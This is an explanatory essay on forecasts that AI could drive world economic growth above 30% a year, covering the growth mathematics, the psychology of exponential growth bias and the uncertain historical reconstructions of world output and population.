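# Explosive economic growth: why the forecasts seem absurd, and what the history of growth can show

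## What the forecasts claim and how growth is measured

Explosive growth means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% now. Some researchers think that AI able to do nearly all human work could raise growth to that rate, perhaps within this century. Most economists don't expect this, and most other people find the idea hard to believe. Part of the case for explosive growth is that growth has sped up greatly before. Ten thousand years ago, by rough estimates, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, whereas it now takes twenty to thirty years.

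The 30% threshold comes from Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He set out the case at length in 2021. In 2020, his colleague David Roodman had built a statistical model of twelve thousand years of growth. Much of the later debate uses their terms and numbers.

### Measuring the world economy

These forecasts are about gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. It is gross domestic product (GDP) for the whole world instead of one country. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives a second way to calculate GWP, which is to multiply the number of people by their average income. The two methods give roughly the same number because what buyers spend on goods and services becomes someone's income.

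For periods that left no sales records, scholars estimate total income by multiplying population by average income. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. Its figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion. Both totals are in 1990 dollars, with foreign incomes converted according to what they buy locally rather than at exchange rates.

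GWP can double because the population doubles, even if nobody gets richer, and most of its growth until about 1800 came from population growth. It can also double without the world making twice as many objects, because a better phone counts for more than a worse one.

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises from one year to the next. Current figures usually come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which makes national statistics comparable and adds its own projections, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. In October the IMF raised the 2026 figure to 3.1%, compared with 3.5% growth in 2025, according to the Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

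Growth rates for the distant past are cruder. Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart, and the growth rate between them is the constant annual rate that would take the economy from the first to the second, so a boom and a collapse in between would not show up in it.

Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the richest, most technologically advanced countries, and the United States is usually used to represent them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) puts it at about 2% a year over the last 150 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives 1.7% a year for the US since 1820, enough to make the average American nearly thirty times richer over two centuries.

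Economists track the frontier because they often split world growth into three parts: frontier growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Catch-up can be fast (China's economy averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018), but it runs out as a country nears the frontier. Population growth is slowing. Roodman therefore thinks a reasonable forecast from present conditions is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

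### Three per cent against thirty

The doubling time is the number of years an economy takes to double at a given growth rate. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction (0.03 for 3%). At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (frontier income per person) | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
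| 3% (world output now) | 23 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 9.5% (China's average, 1979–2018) | 7.6 | 2.5 times | 9.7 times |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 | 14 times | 706 times |

As the last column shows, 3% growth doubles the economy over 25 years, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 700. Over Roodman's whole series, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the economy grew about 46,000-fold. At 30% a year, the same growth would take 41 years.

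Davidson illustrates the rate with familiar technological changes. Factories and homes in Britain and the US switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950; at ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones; at ten times the pace, this would have taken about four years. He also equates a decade of explosive growth with the last hundred years of progress. This slightly overstates the decade's growth, since ten years at 30% multiply output by 14, while a hundred years at 3% multiply it by 19. The tenfold speed-up is an average across the economy, so fundamental physics might advance no faster than today if other fields sped up more than tenfold. Davidson does not claim that the result would be good for anyone.

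In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI count growth as explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. One such year is enough; growth doesn't have to stay at 30% for 25 years. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes rebounds. If a disaster halved world output and the economy recovered within twelve months, growth that year would be 100%, but output would only be back at its previous level. They also require that the figure be one that statistical agencies would measure if they worked at least as well as those of rich countries do now. Otherwise, anyone could declare growth explosive by assigning a large enough value to some new product.

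Other writers use doubling times instead of a threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who calls an AI takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve growth about twice as fast as China's average during its long boom.

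### Growth that speeds up

In economics, "exponential" growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It need not be very fast, as the word implies in everyday speech. An economy that grows at 0.01% a year forever grows exponentially, and so does one that grows at 3%. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

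Suppose an economy takes 100 years to double, then 50 years to double again, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never passes 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, and the economy's size is infinite in year 200. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. No real economy can reach one, so the equation must fail by that date and may well fail long before it.

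Roodman writes both kinds of growth in one formula:

g = s·y^B

Here y is GWP, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the general pace. B, the scale effect, is how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, then y^B equals 1, g is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is 0.5, the economy has to become four times as large before its growth rate doubles. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger, because people get in each other's way or run short of resources.

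The formula also fixes how quickly the doublings shrink. Each one takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. With B at 1 that is one half, which gives the example of 100, 50 and 25 years. With B at 0.5 it is about 71%, and the whole infinite series takes 3.4 times as long as its first doubling. Even at 0.1 the series takes only about fifteen times as long as the first doubling. So any value above 0, if it holds for ever, leads to a singularity, and the size of B affects only how soon. (Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55.)

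From any starting point, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B·g). In the 200-year example, B is 1 and growth starts at 0.5% a year, which gives 1/(1 × 0.005) = 200 years. Growth reaches 3% when 33 years remain and 30% when about 3 years remain. The economy takes 167 years to go from 0.5% to 3%, then 30 years to reach 30%. After 160 years of modest growth, someone living in this economy would reasonably find a forecast of 30% outlandish.

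Here "explosive" always refers to growth above the 30% threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for super-exponential growth of any speed. By that definition, a rise in annual growth from 0.03% to 0.3% over several thousand years is explosive, though very slow. Steady growth of 40% a year is not, because it is exponential, even though it is far above the threshold.

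### Who makes the forecast, and on what condition

Nearly all forecasts of 30% growth are conditional. Davidson's condition is AI that can take over most jobs from people, including those of leading scientists, company founders, and the managers and engineers who keep factories going and improve them. AI that was only a very good office assistant would not meet it. Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%, which already accounts for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive in time.

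Others set much the same condition. Erdil and Besiroglu describe AI that broadly substitutes for human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds robots that replace human manual labour, so that a shortage of workers no longer holds back industry. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in their review of the relevant growth models, consider systems that can automate essentially all work. They find that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically.

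Much of the public disagreement is about whether the condition will be met. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare published forecasts, which range from a marginal effect on world GDP to super-exponential growth. They attribute the gap largely to whether forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn almost any intellectual task a person can. AI researchers tend to expect it, while economists, with a few exceptions, do not. They add that the low forecasts cover only models like GPT-4, which dates from 2023. So an economist who predicts an extra percent or two over a decade and a researcher who predicts an explosion may not be contradicting each other, because their forecasts assume different AI capabilities.

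The remaining claim is that growth would become explosive if AI could do nearly all human work. A sceptic has strong evidence against this, because frontier growth has stayed near 2% a year for a century and a half, with no sign of speeding up, even though firms kept automating tasks throughout.

### The argument from history

People who take explosive growth seriously reply that 150 years is a small part of the historical record. Their argument has four premises.

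1. Growth has sped up greatly over the long run.
2. The speeding up is a pattern that one can project forward, and not a set of accidents.
3. The steadiness of the last century or so has a cause that AI could remove.
4. Past accelerations, and not only the last century, are therefore a proper comparison for AI.

Premise 1 is a claim about data, and the oldest data are poor. Premise 2 is more contentious. The record can be described as a smooth curve with B above 0, but also as a few separate jumps, such as the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, each with its own causes. Two or three jumps in ten thousand years would give little evidence about when to expect the next one.

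A defence of premise 3 has to explain the sceptic's evidence. The usual proposed explanation is the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then birth rates that ends rapid population growth as countries grow richer. Before the transition, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output could again lead to more workers.

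Davidson relies heavily on that step, which separates his position from simple extrapolation. In Roodman's fitted model, GWP reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with no assumption about AI. Roodman grants that this seems crazy, though he thinks the model's good fit still carries some information. Davidson does not trust such models for the present world, because they assume that more output brings more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. He would trust them again only if AI could replace human workers. So if premise 3 is false, even if the long acceleration is real, it may show very little about what AI would do.

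A weaker version of the argument, which Davidson calls the ignorance story, uses only premise 1. It holds that growth has increased a great deal in the past and nobody is sure why, so nobody should rule out a further increase. It gives no date for the next acceleration and no reason to connect it with AI in particular.

History is only one basis for the forecast. Davidson's other main argument starts from growth models that economists built to explain the period since 1900. He changes one assumption, so that machines can substitute very effectively for workers, and finds that the models typically predict explosive growth.

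## Why very fast growth seems absurd

Many people dismiss explosive growth before they have seen any model or data. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview with one of the two Epoch AI researchers mentioned above, the interviewer lists objections ranging from regulation and energy shortages to the worry that "this all sounds kind of crazy, nothing like it's happened before". Anyone can check the historical claim that nothing like it has happened before. But the reaction that it sounds crazy can have causes that have little to do with whether the forecast is true. Psychologists have studied one such cause, people's poor feel for compound growth, for fifty years. Other suggested causes have much less evidence.

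### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes under compound growth. In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on it. They gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the tenth value would be about 22,000 if the pattern continued. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half of that.

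A simple formula fits such guesses well. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b sets the pace, people extend it as if the pace were only βb, with β well below 1. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that β in the 1975 experiment was about 0.20 when people saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. With β at 0.20, a person treats growth of 172% a year as 22%, and carries 148 forward to about 400. The same fraction would turn 30% economic growth into about 5%, and a 706-fold increase over 25 years into less than fourfold. (This is only an illustration, since the pollution index grew much faster than 30% a year.)

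Later researchers have found the same error with more familiar material. Schonger and Sele (2021) asked participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* how many cases an epidemic would reach in 30 days if it began with 974. They gave some participants the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

| Growth of the epidemic | Share of participants biased | Median guess | Correct answer |
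|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Participants showed more bias when growth was faster, and less when it was described by doubling times instead of percentages. Even so, two thirds of those who only had to double a number ten times got it wrong. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median guess among those given percentages was 8,600. The participants were highly educated and knew about the bias.

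People make the same mistake in household finance. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used US surveys that asked people what they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Most people named too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 tends to say 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays the loan down every month and owes only about half of it on average. Households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less. The question also tests knowledge of instalment loans, so savings accounts are a better test of whether people understand compounding. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) found that most participants expected a savings balance to rise in a straight line over 40 years.

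The pandemic let researchers test how well people judged growth they were living through. Known US infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March 2020. In the second half of that month, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies of Americans (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In one, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Some of that error could come from poor memory of the news.

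In another of the studies, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, so memory played no part. They then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some people answered at once, while others first wrote down estimates for four dates in between, three days apart, and gave final figures that were 173% higher. Both groups had the same facts, so the people who answered at once had not worked through the doublings. Working in steps also raised support for social distancing. In the remaining study, a three-sentence warning about the bias partly corrected people's guesses. Earlier researchers had found such warnings nearly useless, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

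Critics mostly question the founding 1975 experiment and the explanation for why people underestimate exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, accepts that the underestimation is well documented but considers the mental process behind it unsettled. He assumes that people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its pace. His opponent, Jones, defended a model in which people extend the series as a polynomial, a sum of powers of time such as squares and cubes.

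That dispute matters because many curves fit the same five numbers. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and its tenth value is 4,353. Someone who gave that answer would count as badly biased, although their formula fits every number they saw. The later experiments mostly avoid this problem, because participants were told the growth rate or the doubling time, so only one answer was correct.

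People judge growth better when it is presented in certain ways. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people do considerably better with a falling series than with a rising one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves. Their estimates fell furthest short on ordinary axes when the epidemic was already advanced, and some came close to the target on logarithmic axes, where equal distances mean equal multiplication. More data points do not seem to help, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, so a longer chart of economic history may not correct anyone's intuition by itself.

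It is less clear how this bias would make people disbelieve forecasts of explosive growth. Participants in the experiments saw a growth rate, or a series that implied one, and underestimated the result. But the forecast is about the rate itself, and someone who doesn't know how much 30% a year adds up to should find that rate less outlandish than someone who has worked it out.

It could work the other way on someone who extends the historical record by eye. If people underestimate how steeply a curve climbs when its growth rate is constant, they will probably underestimate it even more when the rate is rising. They would then expect too little growth if the rate keeps rising, but experiments on duckweed or epidemics can't show whether it will.

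### A lifetime at 3 per cent

Nobody alive has seen the world economy grow at anything like 30% a year. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's report, calls the resulting outlook "Business As Usual" in *This Can't Go On*. World growth has ranged from slightly below zero to about 7% a year, and for an ordinary person 2019 was much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010, and hugely but "not crazily" different from 1980. Karnofsky draws two charts from the same data. The one starting in 1950 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the obvious forecast is that growth will continue at a similar rate. Several futures look possible on the one starting in 5000 BCE, which bends upward until it is nearly vertical.

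A person of seventy has lived through seventy annual growth figures, all far below 30%. These figures all come from one period, with much the same technology and institutions, so they are good evidence about next year's growth but much weaker evidence about growth in an economy where machines do most of the work. Davidson similarly gives recent data more weight in near-term forecasts, because it is newer and better, and gives the longer record more weight as the horizon lengthens.

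Experts can also end up relying on the same short sample. Davidson discusses a survey of experts on growth to 2100. The organisers gave respondents growth rates for 1900–2000 and a warm-up question about recent US growth, but nothing on earlier acceleration or advanced AI. He thinks respondents might have given explosive growth a higher probability if they had seen such material, but nobody has rerun the survey to test this.

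There is a little evidence that experience changes how people handle fast growth. Lammers and colleagues cite work by Keren on Israel in the early 1980s, where living through extremely high inflation seems to have made people more receptive to information that corrected their bias.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the next step, from "unfamiliar" to "unlikely", in a 2007 essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. People who use the absurdity heuristic judge how likely something is by how much it resembles what they already think of as normal. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented the reverse habit, judging an outcome likely because it looks typical. Yudkowsky grants that a person who rejects every strange claim will be right most of the time, with little effort. The heuristic fails when there is good evidence for a strange claim, because the person rejects the claim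 before looking at the evidence.

The rule also treats different kinds of strangeness alike. People who follow it may dismiss an economy that doubles in three years as readily as a perpetual-motion machine, even though the machine conflicts with well-tested physics and the economy conflicts with no known physical law, at least for the first several doublings. The essay is an argument, however, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the public's doubt about explosive growth comes from unfamiliarity.

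### No picture of it, and too many promises

It's hard to say what the extra output would consist of if the world economy grew by 30% a year. If everyone's income rose in proportion, a household earning $50,000 a year would be earning about $700,000 a year after a decade. Few people could list what one such household would buy, let alone billions of them.

Advocates usually describe how the economy would produce the extra output, but not what that output would be. For example, Besiroglu's account in Hear This Idea explains that extra output pays for more AI workers, but it doesn't help anyone imagine daily life in the tenth year of such growth.

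The lack of a detailed picture is a weak reason for disbelief on its own. Nobody in 1700 could have listed the contents of a modern supermarket or explained what a software tester does. Adding detail would not make the forecast more likely, and it might mislead, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, even though each detail is one more thing that could turn out false. But a sceptic can fairly object that a forecaster who can't describe the factories, mines and building sites may have overlooked the one that can't expand quickly.

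Explosive growth also seems absurd because people have heard similar claims before. Nuclear power, the personal computer and the internet were each supposed to transform the economy. Besiroglu has been asked whether AI might disappoint as nuclear power did, and why it should be different from computers and the internet when neither revolutionised productivity. AI itself has disappointed before, in the periods of lost funding and interest that researchers call AI winters. Comparing explosive growth with these cases is a sensible way to make a rough forecast, but it depends on the cases being similar. The forecast is explicitly about a technology that could do most human work, which none of the earlier ones could.

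Another reason for suspicion is that some of the people promoting these forecasts have a stake in them. Companies that sell AI can raise more money if investors believe it will multiply the world economy. Research funders have a different kind of stake. Open Philanthropy wanted estimates of when transformative AI might arrive so that it could decide how much to spend on the risks from advanced AI, among other things. It is reasonable to discount claims that rest on such people's authority, but not arguments whose data and equations are public, since outsiders can check those themselves.

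### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

If unfamiliar speed leads people to forecast too low, we should find that experts underestimated fast changes whose results are now known. Forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for scoring AI systems, come close to testing this.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. The specialists gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI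 Research...* (2026), it judges from recent benchmark results that the median panellist has been substantially underestimating progress.

People who knew the subject and could certainly do compound arithmetic still forecast too low. The superforecasters' result is more interesting, because their usual method of assuming that things change slowly wins most forecasting contests.

This supports the psychological story only in part. Forecasts can be too low for many reasons, including not knowing how much money companies were about to spend. Companies also work hard on well-known benchmarks, so scores there may rise faster than usefulness elsewhere. And the experts were wrong about test scores, not output. World output kept growing at roughly 3% a year while the scores rose sharply, so anyone who doubted that growth would speed up has been right so far.

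### The forager and the farmer

People often respond to the feeling that very fast growth is absurd with a thought experiment that compares today's sceptics to earlier ones. A forager told about the growth that farming would bring, or a farmer told in 1700 that the economy would one day grow by 3% a year, would have laughed and been wrong.

Davidson takes dates from Roodman's data that put numbers on this. The last column gives the growth over 50 years, roughly an adult life.

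| Annual growth of GWP | First exceeded | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 1.015 times |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 1.16 times |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | 4.4 times |
| 30% | never | about 500,000 times |

Before farming, the world's output grew by less than 1.5% in a forager's adult life, which was far too little to notice. Everything foragers had seen, and everything the old people remembered, suggested that the world stayed the same. They had no record of earlier growth and no theory of what might cause more. A forager who was told what farming would bring would have had good reason not to believe it. Cities, writing and kings would have been much harder to believe in than the growth rate. Even at 0.3% a year, output rises only 16% in 50 years, which the farmers themselves would hardly have noticed.

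The farmer of 1700 had a little more to go on, and a real forecast survives from his time. Gregory King, who made one of the first estimates of England's national income, wrote in 1696 that the country's population of about 5.5 million would probably take about 600 years to double. It had doubled by about 1820. King used the best figures anyone had and projected the slow growth he knew about, but growth sped up soon afterwards.

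If he had also had Roodman's series, he would have seen the growth rate rise tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1400, and could have concluded that it might do so again. He would have had little idea when. The previous tenfold rise had taken about 6,400 years, and the next took about 500. With that evidence, he could reasonably have expected the next decade to look like the last one, but not that 3% growth would never happen.

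We choose the sceptics in this thought experiment with hindsight, which is a serious flaw. We imagine a forager and a farmer because we know that farming and industry came. Most foragers lived tens of thousands of years before farming and would have been right to reject a forecast of great change within a century. Real forecasts of this kind have also failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Readers who thought this absurd were right, as population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

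A fair test would be to collect all the forecasts of drastic acceleration that people once found ridiculous and count how many came true. Nobody has such a list, and it would be hard to make one because people record successful forecasts more carefully than failed ones.

The table shows another weakness. Each row's growth rate is ten times the one above, but the steps differ enormously in how much change a person would live through. Moving from 0.3% to 3% turned a 16% gain over 50 years into a 4.4-fold one, and moving to 30% would make it 500,000-fold, if growth could last that long at that rate. A modern sceptic is therefore asked to believe something much further from experience than King was.

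The examples of the forager and the farmer show only that a growth rate can seem absurd to sensible, well-informed people and still occur, and they give no reason to expect that very fast growth will occur.

### Explaining a doubt and refuting it

People who doubt explosive growth because it sounds like science fiction may still be right that it won't happen. Their reason is a bad one, but rejecting it doesn't settle whether explosive growth will happen.

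How much the feeling of absurdity should count can be put in numbers. It is evidence against a forecast only if people are more likely to have it when the forecast is false than when it is true. Suppose that 99% of people would find 30% growth absurd if it were never going to happen, and that 95% would find it absurd even if it were on its way. Take someone who starts with a probability of 10%, Davidson's lower bound for this century. By Bayes' rule, the feeling should move them to

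0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The two percentages are invented, but any pair close together gives much the same result. If people would react this way whether the forecast was right or wrong, their reaction is almost no evidence about it. A sceptic can still start from a probability far below 10%, because the world economy as a whole has never grown by 30%. That argument rests on the historical record and doesn't depend on whether the forecast seems absurd.

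The explanations also fit people who have never thought about compound growth better than they fit economists, who will calculate what 30% a year amounts to if they want to know. Training doesn't fully protect intuition. Lammers and colleagues note that the bias appears among mathematically sophisticated people, and cite a 2009 study by Christandl and Fetchenhauer in which both experts and laypeople misjudged the effects of economic growth. In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, students of the humanities and of the formal sciences misread graphs about equally before a short lesson, and the mathematically trained gained more from it. But those experiments tested quick judgements, and economists' published doubts about explosive growth don't depend on such judgements.

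These objections to explosive growth depend on things like the steadiness of frontier growth since about 1870, and on tasks that might stay slow when everything else speeds up. Someone with a perfect intuition for exponentials could still hold all of them. Some economists may be too sure that data from after 1900 are the right kind because they have spent their careers working with them. If so, their mistake is in the choice of evidence, and the remedy is to argue about which data to use.

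People can also be too quick to accept a forecast of very fast growth, perhaps because they like dramatic futures or because their friends all expect one. Langer, a finance researcher at Münster, found in an experiment with money at stake that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their intuitive judgements of growth. He reports that a pocket calculator can fix the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of the problem. Similarly, an enthusiast who extends twelve thousand years of growth without asking what produced it may get the arithmetic right and still misunderstand the problem.

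## The record of growth from foraging to industry

The first premise of the historical argument is that growth has sped up greatly over the long run. The evidence is a series of GWP estimates, which are only as accurate as the population and income figures behind them. Most of the estimates are for periods when nobody collected such data.

### How to build a twelve-thousand-year series

Roodman explains every step of his series, so it is a good one to examine in detail. For population before 10,000 BCE, he uses three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey proposed in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE (counting earlier human species), 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE to 1400, he follows Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). From 1500, he uses estimates by Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his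 career reconstructing countries' past incomes and populations. The figures for the last few years come from the United Nations.

Income is harder to estimate. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman uses $400 per person a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. Maddison also estimated world income per person for 1 CE ($467), 1000 ($453) and a handful of dates from 1500 on. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell along with population. Eighteen of the twenty income figures in his series between 5000 BCE and 1400 come from this assumption.

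Very little of this record was measured, and the rest is inferred or assumed. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread only in the nineteenth (Guinnane 2021, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*). *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett 1997) starts its comparison of incomes in rich countries in 1870 because nearly complete national accounts for them begin then.

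Historians can estimate past population and income well where records survive, as in England and France, but most of the world has no comparable records. The historians Wrigley and Schofield estimated England's population back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census, subtracting estimated births, and adding back deaths and net emigrants. For France, wages and prices in documents such as the accounts of work on Chartres Cathedral support income estimates going back to about 1280.

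Maddison's usual method was to take a country's income relative to others in 1990 and project it backward using national growth rates. Small errors in those rates compound, so an error of 0.1 percentage points a year puts the income estimate off by about 22% after two centuries. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) reports that newer comparisons of incomes between countries often differ markedly from his projections, and it rebuilds his database to account for them. Our World in Data's long-run series, updated in July 2026, joins the newer database to current official statistics but still draws on Maddison's figures from 2010.

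In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), the economist Brad De Long estimated the missing incomes differently. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. For years before 1820, he had population figures but no incomes, so he used this relationship to estimate incomes from population growth. This gives about $344 per person in 10,000 BCE, $404 in 1 CE and $512 in 1500.

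Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when people were escaping subsistence also holds for the period when they were stuck near it. De Long's method also fits poorly with the estimates Maddison later published for earlier dates. In those estimates, income fell slightly between 1 CE and 1000 and then grew 25% by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first period and a very small one in the second.

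De Long's preferred figures include a further adjustment for new goods. He estimated that about three quarters of present-day spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, and ordinary price comparisons don't capture the benefit of having them. So he multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment raises annual growth of world output between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% to 2.8%. Roodman leaves it out because new goods also appeared before 1800 and nobody knows how to value those.

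When De Long reprinted the paper on Equitable Growth's website in 2014, he wrote that it needed updating because his thinking on a number of issues had changed. Even so, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, finds that only De Long's and the Maddison Project's estimates of long-run world growth come close to best practice.

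### How far the population estimates differ

For growth before 1800, population matters much more than income because it changed much more. The U.S. Census Bureau table *Historical Estimates of World Population* lists differing figures side by side.

| Date | Lowest estimate (millions) | Highest estimate (millions) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 20 | 4 |
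| 1 CE | 170 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 1900 | 1,550 | 1,762 | 1.1 |

The long-run series that De Long found were close together, except for Blaxter's estimate for 5000 BCE, which is about eight times the usual figure. Roodman thinks the series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. De Long adds that this agreement doesn't make them correct. Authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so several books that agree may all rely on the same guess.

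That guess often comes from an atlas that McEvedy, a psychiatrist, and Jones wrote for general readers. They admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane examined how they arrived at their numbers. They cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 for Burma, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. They have England's population growing by exactly 750,000 in each half of the seventeenth century. They assign the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries.

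Their world total for 1 CE is more worrying. They put it 100 million below the total for 1000, partly because that fitted an exponentially rising curve, which they thought everyone agreed was the right description of population growth. Anyone who fits a smooth curve to the atlas will therefore partly recover this assumption. Maddison's database is not an independent check, because he relied extensively on the atlas for the years before 1500.

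More research doesn't always settle these questions. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America before European contact, excluding most of Mexico, ran from 1.2 to 18 million. Later work narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 6.1 million, but the highest estimate is still about five times the lowest.

The figures for foragers are even weaker. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, dismissed Deevey's numbers as forty-year-old speculations from a single source. He used newer ones instead, including half a million people at around 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman then found that the inhabited area and population density in Weiss's paper multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million, and Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. Roodman went back to Deevey's numbers because nothing else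 was clearly better.

HYDE, a database of past populations and land use that climate modellers use, at least comes with uncertainty ranges: ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. The last range runs from zero people to double the estimate. HYDE's compilers don't say how likely the true figures are to fall within these ranges.

### Growth by era

The rates below are averages over each period, worked out from Roodman's population and income figures.

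| Period | GWP growth a year | Years to double | Population growth a year | Growth of income per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 300,000–10,000 BCE | 0.0005% | 145,000 | 0.0005% | 0 (assumed) |
| Farming, 10,000 BCE–1500 | 0.045% | 1,550 | 0.041% | 0.004% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 223 | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
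| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 22 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The growth rate rose in every period up to 1973 and has been lower since. Growth also sped up during the nineteenth century, from 0.8% a year before 1870 to 2.1% between 1870 and 1913.

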